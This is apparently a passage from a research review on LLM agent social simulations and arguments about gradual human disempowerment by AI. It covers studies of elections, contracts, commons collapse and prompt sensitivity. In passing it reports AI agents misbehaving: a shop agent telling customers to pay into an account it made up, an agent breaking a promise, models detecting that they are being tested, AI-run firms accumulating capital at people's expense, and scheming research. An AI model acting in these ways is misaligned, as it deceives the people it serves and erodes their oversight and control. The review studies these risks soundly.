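By contrast, older rule-based agents behave much as theory predicts. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), cooperation among such agents collapsed faster after the experimenters switched punishment off.

In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose every round whether to join a group that rewards and punishes its members. This is a reasonable model of a club, but people can't opt out of criminal law, and firms would probably opt out of labour law if they could.

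The most complete simulated legal system of this kind is *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). LLMs play the legislature, the court and the enforcement agency in disputes between workers and employers. Wang and colleagues found that a transparent and effective legal system protected the workers better. They modeled corruption as a probability that the court's judgment changes. The researchers set this probability themselves, so it can't rise in response to the government no longer needing workers, which is the change Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

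Wang and colleagues also compared simulated crime with official statistics in four countries. They gave each of 10,000 agents a single situation, such as a bar fight, with one illegal option. In one rich country the real assault rate was 0.0026 per person. Agents running on Qwen2.5 chose assault at a rate of 0.0025, while agents running on Llama 3.3 did so at 0.1199, 46 times the real rate. The close match for Qwen2.5 means little, because the real rate is recorded assaults per person and the simulated rate is the share of agents who chose assault in one invented bar fight.

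Crime fell when the researchers told the agents that punishment was more severe. But the agents never faced a court, so this shows only how an LLM responds to a description of the law.

### Offices with and without power

People could keep every formal right and still lose influence if the offices they vote for stop deciding anything. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested a small version of this. They ran 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days each, with six identical agents per world running on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 a day and 0.08 per model call, and stops permanently at zero. Agents can earn 14, 22 and 34 units by solving three daily cybersecurity puzzles, but they can attempt only the puzzles assigned to them.

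The main comparison used 12 of these worlds, and the agents in all of them held elections with the same campaigns and the same office. In six worlds the winner assigned the puzzles. In the other six the winner was a figurehead, and the software assigned the puzzles at random.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini coefficients, one for the tasks each agent had received and one for the energy it held. This index was 0.085 higher where the winner had real power (p = 0.025, exactly the limit they had set in advance). The increase appeared with both GPT and DeepSeek agents. Leaders with power also gave themselves more of the work, but they left fewer days without any assignment, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter.

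Nearly all of the effect came from energy, whose Gini coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for tasks. Dead agents count as having no energy, so the index partly measures who survived. Even so, the result supports Zhang and Shang's main claim that differences between agents depend on rights the software enforces, not on titles. In four other worlds, they replaced the political vocabulary with neutral symbols but let winners keep their power over the work. Agents still competed for the office, and slightly more of them stood for it.

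In one world, a candidate promised another agent one of the day's three tasks in return for its support. The candidate won, gave all three to others, and later admitted that it had broken its promise. The agent it had promised the task to could vote differently next time, but had no court to enforce the deal.

This experiment doesn't reproduce the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Power over the work passed from an elected agent to a random draw, which has no interests. In a real economy, it would more likely pass to a firm or an AI system that gains from keeping it.

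Elections can also matter when the winner cannot enforce anything. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, simulated groups that shared a resource, such as fish in a lake, which would run out if they took too much. Candidates proposed plans, the group voted, and the winning plan guided how much members took but did not bind them. Over 640 runs, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer.

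The two studies don't really conflict. A shared plan helps when everyone wants the lake to last and needs to know how much to take. Zhang and Shang's agents were competing for three tasks a day, and a plan that no one can enforce doesn't settle who gets them.

However, the gain may not come from voting. Candidates also take from the resource, and the researchers gave them personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive, while groups without leaders had only neutral members. With eight GPT-4o agents and honest leaders, groups with a permanent leader who cared about everyone's welfare scored 221, compared with 179 for groups with elected leaders and 118 for groups without leaders. Groups with a permanent competitive leader scored only 101. Elections seem to have helped mainly by making it harder to get stuck with a bad leader.

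### Property rights as an assumption

Leaving out the police may make a simulation look too violent, but taking property rights for granted, as Douglas complains modellers do, can bias it the other way. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, energy moves between agents only if its holder chooses to send it, and in simulated Pokhara no agent has a tool for stealing. The software therefore protects all agents' holdings perfectly, without using any of their resources, however power is distributed. Simulations like these can't show a state that stops defending citizens it no longer needs, so they will tend to understate disempowerment.

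Contracts are sometimes less secure than property. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market where 25 agents hire each other for tasks such as data analysis. The software guarantees the seller half of the agreed price. The buyer inspects the work and decides whether to pay the rest, and no outside court reviews the decision. Buyers underpaid for 14% of the adequate work, although some of this was probably misjudgment, because they were poor at telling mediocre work from bad.

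Liu and colleagues' software also lets a third party settle payments, so researchers could add a kind of court and see what changes. To address Douglas's complaint, they would have to make the court depend on someone, for example by using tax revenue to pay the agents that enforce contracts, then shifting the source of that revenue from workers to AI firms. If enforcement of the workers' claims then got worse, the simulation would have produced something like the step Kulveit and colleagues predict. The result would still be about LLM judges, which might be more or less loyal to whoever pays them than human judges are.

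### Credits and capital

Capital is property that earns a return without being used up, such as a building, a machine or a share in a company. In the disempowerment argument, ownership of capital determines who receives the income when machines do the work. AI operations could also build up capital by reinvesting what they earn, and so come to outbid people for land and energy.

Simulated towns usually have credits instead, which agents earn and then spend. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, an agent's energy changes as follows from one day to the next:

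energy tomorrow = energy today − cost of model calls − daily charge + task rewards + transfers received − transfers sent

This equation does not depend on how much the agent already owns. Across the main 12 worlds, an agent paid an average of about 4.9 units a day, including its model calls. If savings earned 5% a day, an agent with 100 units would receive 5 units a day and could live forever without being assigned another task. The elected leader would then have no power over it. Without returns, every agent always needs more work, so the leader's power looks greater than it would if savings earned returns.

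These agents also used more energy than they earned. In the main 12 worlds, they earned 944 units by solving 62 tasks and used about 1,468 units on 18,349 model calls. An economy that uses more than it produces can't show what happens when AI produces far more than people do.

How much this omission matters is easier to see from the human share of income:

human share = (wages + return on human-owned capital) / output

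Suppose that all income goes either to labour or to capital, and that only people earn wages. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Labour's share of output | Capital that people own | Human share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do most of the work | 60% | 90% | 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 96% |
| AI does most of the work | 10% | 90% | 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 91% |
| AI does most of the work and people own less | 10% | 50% | 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55% |

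The capital that people don't own stands for assets that benefit no person, for example because AI systems control them through companies without human shareholders.

A simulation that includes wages but not ownership would overstate the effect of automation on people's income. It would show their income falling from 60% of output to 10% when AI takes over the work, but the true fall is 5 percentage points because people own most of the machines. It would also show no change between the second and third cases, although the loss of ownership cuts people's share of output by another 36 points.

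The falling wage share in simulated Pokhara is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the rest of the revenue doesn't seem to have reached any owner.

The human share also doesn't show how income is divided among people. Suppose that wages are spread evenly and the richest tenth of people own 90% of all human-owned capital. When AI takes over most of the work, the human share falls only from 96% to 91%, but the income of the other nine-tenths falls from about 58% of output to 17%.

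Ownership can also shift slowly without force. Suppose all capital earns 5% a year, and people spend enough of their return that their capital grows by only 2% a year, while AI-controlled firms reinvest everything. If people start with 90% of the capital, they will own half of it after about 76 years. The Pokhara researchers' longest run covered 26 weeks, and a simulation without returns on capital would not show this shift even if it ran for 76 years.

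### Income without being needed

People might keep most of the income and still lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues link much of people's influence to being needed, and a shareholder who lives on dividends can't go on strike. The oil states are the nearest real example. If this is right, the drop from 96% to 91% in the example badly understates the change. Before the drop, most of people's income pays for work that someone needs them to do, but afterwards most of it depends on the law continuing to recognise their shares.

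Owners of capital do have some power, though. They can vote out a company's directors, sell their shares, or pay for political campaigns, and rich people who never worked have often been influential. People disagree about whether this power would last once police, administrators and company managers were mostly AI systems too.

A simulation could separate the effect of having income from the effect of being needed. Half of the towns could pay people for work that a simulated government relies on, and the other half could pay them the same amount as dividends. If the government gave less attention to the dividend towns, that would count against the idea that income is enough to keep its attention. Zhang and Shang's comparison of real and figurehead leaders is a good model, because it kept the elections the same and changed only the leaders' power. Neither their study nor the Pokhara and Diagon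 simulations included a similar test of income.

### What an agent can lose

A stake is something people can gain or lose through their own decisions. Stakes give displaced workers a reason to resist and firms a reason to automate before their competitors do. Without them, simulated workers may not resist and simulated employers may not hurry, so automation could happen faster or slower in the simulation than in reality.

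For an LLM agent, a stake could be its continued operation, its chance of being copied, or a resource that limits what it can do later, such as computing credits. A number that the agent sees but that changes nothing is at best a description of a stake. According to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), penalties "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls". A simulation that fines agents in a currency that buys nothing is therefore unlikely to show much about how fines work.

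In four worlds, Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive from the prompt but kept the energy rules. Agents helped each other about as much as before, and all of them still died. In four other worlds, the researchers still displayed energy balances but removed their consequences, so an agent with no energy could carry on.

Transfers between agents fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, and transfers that kept a neighbour alive fell from 12 to none. The agents still competed over who got the tasks, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work. Consequences affected whether agents shared energy much more than wording did.

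The result comes almost entirely from the two GPT worlds, which accounted for 39 of the 40 lost transfers. The DeepSeek agents had hardly shared energy to begin with. They reacted by making many more promises of work, while the number of promises in the GPT worlds didn't change. It is also sensible not to give away energy that nobody needs. The agents took account of the rules, but this doesn't show that they minded dying in anything like the way a person does.

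Every six rounds, the Diagon market deletes its poorest agent and copies its richest. When Liu and colleagues deleted three agents every three rounds instead, the quality of work and the agents' wealth both fell sharply, though some economists might have expected stronger competition to improve the work. This isn't a clean test of higher stakes, because agents relied on repeated trade with partners they knew, and those partners disappeared more often under the new rule.

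### What laboratory stakes show about people

Economists have debated for years whether small payments in a laboratory reveal how people behave when more is at stake. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Steven Levitt and John List (2007) argued that laboratory behaviour depends partly on who is watching, how the experimenter frames the task, who chooses to take part and how much money is involved. One of their examples was List's study of sports-card dealers, who rewarded generous buyers with better cards in an experiment but did so much less when they didn't know anyone was studying them.

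Experimental economists replied that these problems are not special to laboratories. Armin Falk and James Heckman (2009) pointed out that every field study also has its own participants and circumstances, and that experimenters can vary the stakes and scrutiny to measure their effects. Colin Camerer compared studies that had measured the same behaviour in the laboratory and in the field, and found that the results mostly agreed. Camerer and Robin Hogarth had earlier reviewed 74 experiments and found that higher payments most often left average performance unchanged.

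Stakes matter a lot for some decisions, though. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing. People often reject unfair splits of small sums. When Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the game in villages in northeast India with sums worth months of wages, hardly anyone rejected an unfair split.

Simulated workers may protest more readily than real ones, because they can reject a pay cut without going hungry or falling behind on rent. But they may also lack the desperation that sometimes leads people who are losing their homes to take risks a comfortable person wouldn't. Raising the sums in the prompt doesn't solve this, because an offer of a million imaginary dollars has the same consequences for an LLM as an offer of ten.

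The defence of laboratory experiments is stronger when the AI agents themselves are the subject of study. Researchers can give an agent a real budget, vary the amount and see what changes. They can also vary whether the agent appears to be observed, which matters if models can often detect that they are in a test.

### A shop with real money

In Project Vend, Anthropic gave a version of its Claude model a real budget and let it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people stocked the shelves.

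That June, Anthropic reported that the shop had lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told them to pay into an account it had made up. It also didn't take up one customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent acting as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited this more to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, than to the chief executive.

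The agents also ran into a legal problem in the second phase, when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead. The agents were keen until someone pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. A simulated town would include this law only if its designers thought of it, but the shop was subject to every law that applied in California, including those that nobody at Anthropic had considered.

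However, when the agent in this shop sold at a loss, Anthropic and Andon Labs lost the money, and the agent lost nothing that is easy to identify. Most customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking it, so the shop's losses may overstate how badly it would do with ordinary shoppers. People also bore the consequences when AI personas divided up the Californian village's fund. In these cases real money was at stake for people but not for the agents, so such deployments are better evidence about companies that use AI agents than about what the agents would do to protect themselves.

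### Opening the sandbox

Project Vend was more realistic than a simulated town partly because its boundary with the outside world was open. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other. Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. People can build such an economy deliberately, for example to run experiments safely, or it can arise by itself as more people use agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and very permeable one to arise by accident unless something changes.

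A simulated town and the outside world can influence each other, and each direction carries different risks. Emergence World's agents could read live news, so outside events could affect the town. This made the simulation a little more realistic but harder to repeat, since nobody can rerun the same two weeks of news. When agents in the second Claude town contacted real people, they began to influence the outside world too.

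Simulated Pokhara has almost no contact with the outside world, which is why its researchers could control it so tightly. If real tourists could spend real money there, the researchers would learn whether visitors accept the prices and whether café owners complain. But they could no longer choose how many tourists came, run the same two weeks nine times, or be sure that an agent's bad decision would harm nobody.

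Tomašev and colleagues think that a completely sealed sandbox "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses for their work to have any value. That is true of a market meant to be useful. Sealing an experiment has obvious advantages, but researchers then know less about whether its results apply elsewhere.

Openness also lets crises spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, and many researchers think trading programs reacting to each other made it worse. Tomašev and colleagues fear that AI agents could cause something similar, and that in a permeable sandbox it could damage the real economy before anyone could react. They suggest that a separate currency for agents might contain such a crisis. This would work only partly, since agents would still have to exchange that currency for ordinary money to buy anything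 outside the sandbox.

A researcher can connect a simulated town to the outside world in steps. Recorded prices keep the experiment repeatable, but live news makes it less so. Messages to people who have agreed to take part add human reactions at a modest risk, and a small real budget adds losses that somebody will notice. Each step brings in some of the missing law and stakes, as the onion contract did, and makes it harder to tell which change caused which result.

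Nobody will control permeability in this way in the real economy. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it results from the choices of many firms, users and governments, and that none of them can set it alone. They also note that an accidental, fully open sandbox would in practice be the same as AI agents taking part in the existing economy. Researchers could observe it, but they couldn't stop it and run it again.

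## Claims that something can happen

An existence claim is a claim that X happens in at least one case. One genuine case proves it and refutes the claim that X never happens. Simulations suit such claims well because researchers can easily produce many cases and read the logs to see what happened in each.

But one case shows almost nothing about how often something happens. If a researcher simulates 50 towns and reports the one that burned down, that case supports the claim "such a town can burn down" as well as it would if all 50 had burned. A case also proves the claim only for the model, prompt and rules that produced it.

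### What Schelling's coins refuted

Schelling's segregation model shows that sharply separated neighbourhoods can arise even when residents don't insist on living among their own kind. The model represents residents as coins, and a coin with eight neighbours stays where it is if at least three of them are like it, even if the other five are not. When a coin moves away, its old neighbours of the same kind each have one fewer neighbour like them, which may cause another of them to move. The move also makes the coin's new neighbourhood a little more uniform.

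This doesn't show that American cities became segregated in this way. Discriminatory laws and lenders also played a part, and the model contains neither. Philosophers call such a result a how-possibly explanation, a term that goes back to William Dray in 1957. It only describes how something could have come about.

Philosophers disagree about whether people learn anything about the world when a model shows that something can happen. Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009) that readers learned something from Schelling's segregation model, because it gave them a reason to doubt that segregation must come from strongly racist preferences. Roberto Fumagalli replied in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016) that people can't learn about the world from a model alone if it has no established resemblance to the world.

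Whether the coin model is enough seems to depend on which belief it is meant to refute. It is enough to refute the belief that mild preferences can never add up to sharp separation. For a belief about families in Detroit, the reader also needs evidence that families move for reasons somewhat like the rules for moving the coins.

### Which premises have this form

The argument for gradual disempowerment relies on several claims that something can happen. The most important is that a group can reach a bad outcome that none of its members aims for, because the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Another is that an economy can grow while people's share of it shrinks, which can be shown with arithmetic alone. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that firms will replace most workers, and that they will do so before laws can adapt. These are predictions about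 what will happen, and no single simulated town could establish them.

The premise about groups doesn't depend on AI either. In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon explained how competing boats deplete a fishery that nobody owns, and Garrett Hardin made the "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities often avoid it, for example by monitoring each other and punishing repeat offenders more heavily. The narrower open question is whether groups of LLM agents also ruin shared resources, even though developers train them to be helpful and their training data presumably covers overfishing.

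### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents that run on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or ten each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses permanently. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same mathematics.

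Each model played 15 runs, and a run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4 in one. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never succeeded, and most of those exhausted the resource within a month or two.

These are real instances of the premise, because Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation, and every agent lost its future catch when the lake died. They think the agents mostly failed to work out the long-term effects of their choices. The agents did much better when they were also told that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, an instruction quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). But if the models were simply bad at thinking ahead, better models might not have the problem.

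### Newer models and scarcer lakes

Newer models do better, but only while fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in an extended version of GovSim. Each of the five agents needed seven tons of fish a round (35 tons in total), from its catch or its savings, or it dropped out for good. In half of the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and they were bound by the laws that passed.

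| Lake | Sustainable catch at its final size | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 100 tons | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 tons | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage covers 40 runs. The gain from laws on the normal lake is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons. The figures aren't comparable with the 2024 ones because agents in the original GovSim could not starve.

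The two shrinking lakes are imperfect evidence for the premise because some of the loss there was unavoidable: the smallest can't feed five agents from fishing alone. The normal lake, which could have fed all the agents, gives clearer evidence. Without laws, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished it in every round and ruined it in under three rounds on average.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger case. Four copies of one model each play a household that produces solar power by day and needs electricity at night. Each is told to keep its own supply running. They can store energy, use less, or draw on a shared reserve that refills by itself, fastest when it is neither full nor empty. They cannot talk to each other. The researchers kept demand the same and changed only how fast the reserve refilled.

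Copies of GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the most it could replace. When demand was 20% above that level, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum replacement. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, and all the agents later had worse service.

The researchers also calculated that even perfectly selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. So the outcome was avoidable, and it left the agents worse off by the only standard they had been given.

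*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also holds that well-behaved agents can form badly behaved groups, but it concedes that none of the studies it reviews shows that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. This is a fair objection to stronger readings of results like these. The disempowerment premise, however, requires only that nobody was trying to bring about the bad outcome, not that the agents were perfectly aligned. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similarly modest standard, describing agents that each act rationally on their own objectives and together produce unfair or inefficient results.

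A larger difference is that the agents in these simulations ruin themselves, whereas in the disempowerment scenario firms and governments run by AI might do very well while people lose out. A closer test would include people, or stand-ins for them, who depend on the lake but have no right to fish in it.

### Prompts that give the hypothesis away

Some apparent instances are misleading. An agent may do what a study predicts because its prompt tells it to, or because it recognises the experiment. The audit that Huxiu reported comes from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), whose current version, from September 2026, covers 576 simulations in 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements. Agents should have distinct profiles, interact, remember, receive minimal instructions about how to behave and be unaware of the hypothesis, and researchers should compare the results with real human data. Only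 14 of the simulations clearly met all six.

To test for awareness, the auditors gave the original instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer what each study was about. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. They were right about 91% of the time for games about public goods and shared resources, the category that includes GovSim. They were right 25% of the time for open-ended societies, the category closest to Emergence World, but it contained only ten studies.

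In an earlier pilot with older models, the overall rate was 50.8%. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, which they had selected differently, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Agents that recognise an experiment when asked may not act on that knowledge. The auditors reran five published simulations to see whether these flaws affected the results. In one about fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, as humans do. Without this instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents' friendships had appeared to settle into balanced patterns, such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", as one theory predicts. The share of balanced relationships fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to infer who liked whom from conversation.

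According to the abstract, such effects "often vanish or reverse", which is somewhat too strong. Four of the five effects became weaker, but the fifth, in which a few members of a growing network collect most of the friends, persisted. How often prompts steer agents is also uncertain. The models that classified 50.6% of prompts as steering agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to count ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

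*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that ask only how a group of machines behaves. GovSim can be read as one of these, so its results aren't invalid just because models recognise the game. But a model that recognises a tragedy of the commons may restrain itself because it knows the lesson, which would make a collapse more informative and a success less so. It could also overuse the resource because that is how the story goes. There is slight evidence against this second possibility, since the larger models in the original GovSim, which presumably know the story better, preserved the resource more often.

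One sentence in a prompt can greatly change an outcome. Rehm showed agents a law that would remove one of them from a starving community and asked them to vote. With no added note, they accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. These results show that LLM agents can sacrifice themselves for the group and that they can refuse to, but neither finding is very informative without specifying what note, if any, the agents were given.

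### Stories the model has already read

An LLM may also reproduce an outcome from its training text. The best example is the simulation in *Artificial Leviathan*, a paper by Dai, Zhang and colleagues named after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book. Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all and escape it by submitting to a sovereign.

Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 start with some food and land. Every day, each agent can farm, trade, give something away or rob another. A victim can fight back, or concede and become the robber's subordinate in return for protection. At first, more than 60% of actions were robberies. In all four baseline runs, one agent ended up ruling all the others. This happened on day 21 in the run the paper describes in detail. Robbery then became rarer, and farming and trade more common.

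Dai and colleagues see this as a sign that LLMs can model complex social dynamics, but their prompt already contains much of Hobbes's theory. It tells agents that they are self-centred, suspicious of others, eager for glory and afraid of violent death, and that they should rob someone if they run short of food. It also mentions a "commonwealth" and superiors who punish cheats. The rules also favour a commonwealth. Agents are told that conceding is permanent, and the software doesn't let subordinates resist their superiors, so loyalties can build up more easily than they can dissolve.

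The agents might have ended up with a ruler because they found one useful, followed the prompt or continued a familiar story. Four runs with the same ending can't distinguish these explanations. Neutral wording in the prompt wouldn't settle the question either, because GPT-3.5's training data almost certainly included a lot of writing about Hobbes.

The PIMMUR audit suggests running experiments invented after 1950 on models trained only on older texts. This wouldn't help here, since *Leviathan* was published about 300 years before 1950. A better test might be to keep the food, land and robbery, base the prompt on a rival theory such as Rousseau's, and see whether a sovereign still appears.

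Dai and colleagues varied several settings, including the number of agents and how aggressive they were, and report that the pattern mostly held. They also found that settings which made GPT-3.5's answers less random could delay or prevent the rise of a ruler. Dai and colleagues cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who requires a social simulation to be robust and its quantities to be identifiable in the real world. Arnold thinks Schelling's model meets both requirements and Robert Axelrod's tournaments on cooperation do not, because varying them changes the conclusions. The Hobbes simulation is weak on the second requirement, because it isn't clear how to measure a real person's desire for glory on its scale.

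The remaining claim is that GPT-3.5 agents with Hobbes's assumptions in their prompts can end up under one ruler. This is true, but few people would have thought it impossible.

### Measures with misleading names

A real instance can also be mislabeled. Rehm's main measure, "intact-community survival", counts a run as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. Agents that the others vote out do not count as starved. In a variant where a single agent could pass laws without a vote, Qwen 3.5 122B achieved "intact" survival in 80% of runs on the scarcest lake, with an average of 1.8 of the five agents remaining at the end. The paper explains the definition, but a reader who sees only the name would probably assume that all five agents remained.

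The original measure can mislead in the opposite direction because it tracks the resource and not the agents. On the normal lake, groups running on Mistral Large 3 without laws never overfished and reached the last round every time. But an average of only 1.6 agents survived, because the others starved even though the lake had enough fish for everyone. The original measure would not show this bad outcome, which no one aimed at either.

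In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of research on AI scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts several decades ago to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

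The best-known case is the chimpanzee Nim, who produced strings of signs that looked like sentences. Herbert Terrace's team studied the video recordings and concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers rather than forming sentences.

One anecdote can prove an existence claim only if the researchers have ruled out other explanations, and a comparison condition helps them do that. In the energy simulation, the same agents with the same instructions preserved the reserve when it refilled fast enough, so neither the instructions nor a habit of acting out tragedies can by itself explain why they depleted it when it refilled more slowly. A single run of a town that ends in arson lacks this kind of comparison.

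### Whether possibility is cheap

A sceptic could say that nearly anything is possible, so showing that something is possible teaches us very little. This is a good objection to simulations with the result built in, such as a town programmed so that its agents always burn it down. It is also a good objection to claims of logical possibility, which require only that a description not contradict itself.

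The energy result is much narrower. It concerns particular models that companies already sell, given an ordinary instruction to keep a service running, in an environment where the agents could have done better. The experiment could have come out differently, and it did when energy was plentiful. So it refutes a belief that someone might hold, such as an engineer's expectation that agents will leave some of a shared computing budget unused if each of them needs it next week. That engineer now has a reason to test the system before relying on it.

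However, GPT-4o's failures in 2024 don't show that its successors will fail, and a developer could train the problem away. Small changes in the set-up can also change the result. Piatti and colleagues found that letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and Faulkner and colleagues found that elected leaders made a shared resource last more than twice as long. Evidence that current agents can fail this way when they can't communicate may therefore not apply to a company whose agents can communicate.

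The claim also covers only four agents and a battery. A national economy has courts, regulators and owners who might step in, so whether a similar failure is possible there depends on how well they work. The simulation helps the disempowerment argument by removing the objection that harm on this scale would need someone to intend it, but it doesn't show that the argument's other steps are possible.

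### Why a peaceful run does not show safety

A claim that a system is safe covers every condition in which people will use it, while a peaceful run is only one case in one of those conditions. A single failure can therefore refute the claim, but no number of peaceful runs can fully prove it.

A few peaceful runs put only a loose upper limit on how often failure happens under the same conditions. If a group fails with probability p in each run, the chance of five peaceful runs in a row is (1 − p)⁵. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 45%, so five peaceful runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in two. After 100 peaceful runs, the limit falls to about 3%.

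Agents that manage a shared resource well under one set of conditions can fail when the conditions change. On Rehm's normal lake without laws, groups running on GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five runs. Their agents caught an average of seven tons each per round, exactly what they needed. An observer would have seen nothing to worry about in those runs. On the lake that shrank to 56 tons, all five runs failed after seven rounds.

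The same restraint depleted the lake there. Five agents that take seven tons each remove 35 tons per round. A full lake of 56 tons falls to 21, which doubles to 42. The next catch leaves seven, which doubles to 14, too little to feed the group. Four agents would have needed 28 tons, exactly what a full lake can supply every round. The agents took what they needed in the peaceful runs, but those runs didn't test whether they would take less when they had to.

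A disempowerment simulation in which people and AI firms share a growing economy could be just as misleading. It might stay peaceful while there is enough land and energy for both, without showing what the firms would do in a shortage. Researchers can learn more from peaceful runs by steadily worsening conditions until the outcome changes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did this with the refill rate and found that the reserve held when demand equalled the maximum replacement but declined when demand was 10% higher.

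## Claims about how something happens

A mechanism claim names a cause of an outcome and the steps that lead from one to the other. For example, "wages stayed flat because owners kept the extra money" is a mechanism claim, and it can be false even if wages did stay flat while revenue rose. The remedy for gradual disempowerment depends on the cause. If owners have no reason to share, a law could give them one, but if they never considered sharing, a reminder might be enough.

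Simulations are good for establishing mechanisms because researchers can change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which no government can do with a country. They need to repeat the comparison with many random seeds to rule out chance, and with several models to rule out one model's quirks. If they think the factor works through an intermediate step, they also need to check that changing the factor changes that step, and that changing the step directly changes the outcome.

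Holding everything else fixed is hard with LLM agents, because every instruction must have some wording and layout, and the experimenter may not think of the layout as a choice.

### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues at the University of Southern California measured how much such choices can matter. They had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose each round to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

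Every persona described the agent as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph of prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each condition 30 times.

When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with a bulleted persona than with a prose one. The same team's October paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports cooperation rates of 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with bullets, a gap of 75.2 points. So two researchers who differed only in how they formatted the persona could have reached opposite conclusions, one that GPT-5.2 agents almost always cooperate and the other that they mostly betray each other.

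The table format made agents the most ruthless. Against a program that always cooperates, agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose persona. A player gets 3 points a round for cooperating with this program and 5 for exploiting it, so the agents with the table must have exploited it almost every round and the agents with the prose almost never.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. The gaps in this table are in percentage points of cooperation between two LLM agents.

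| Model | Gap between formats, May paper | Largest gap between any two formats, October paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | about 1 | 7.7 |

The two DeepSeek figures probably differ because the October paper reports the largest gap among the three formats. Either way, a team that tested only DeepSeek would have thought the format hardly mattered.

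Ye and colleagues also varied how they described the game and how they showed agents its history. Moral wording ("cooperate fairly" versus "exploit") raised cooperation, while changing the layout of the history usually shifted it by less than ten points.

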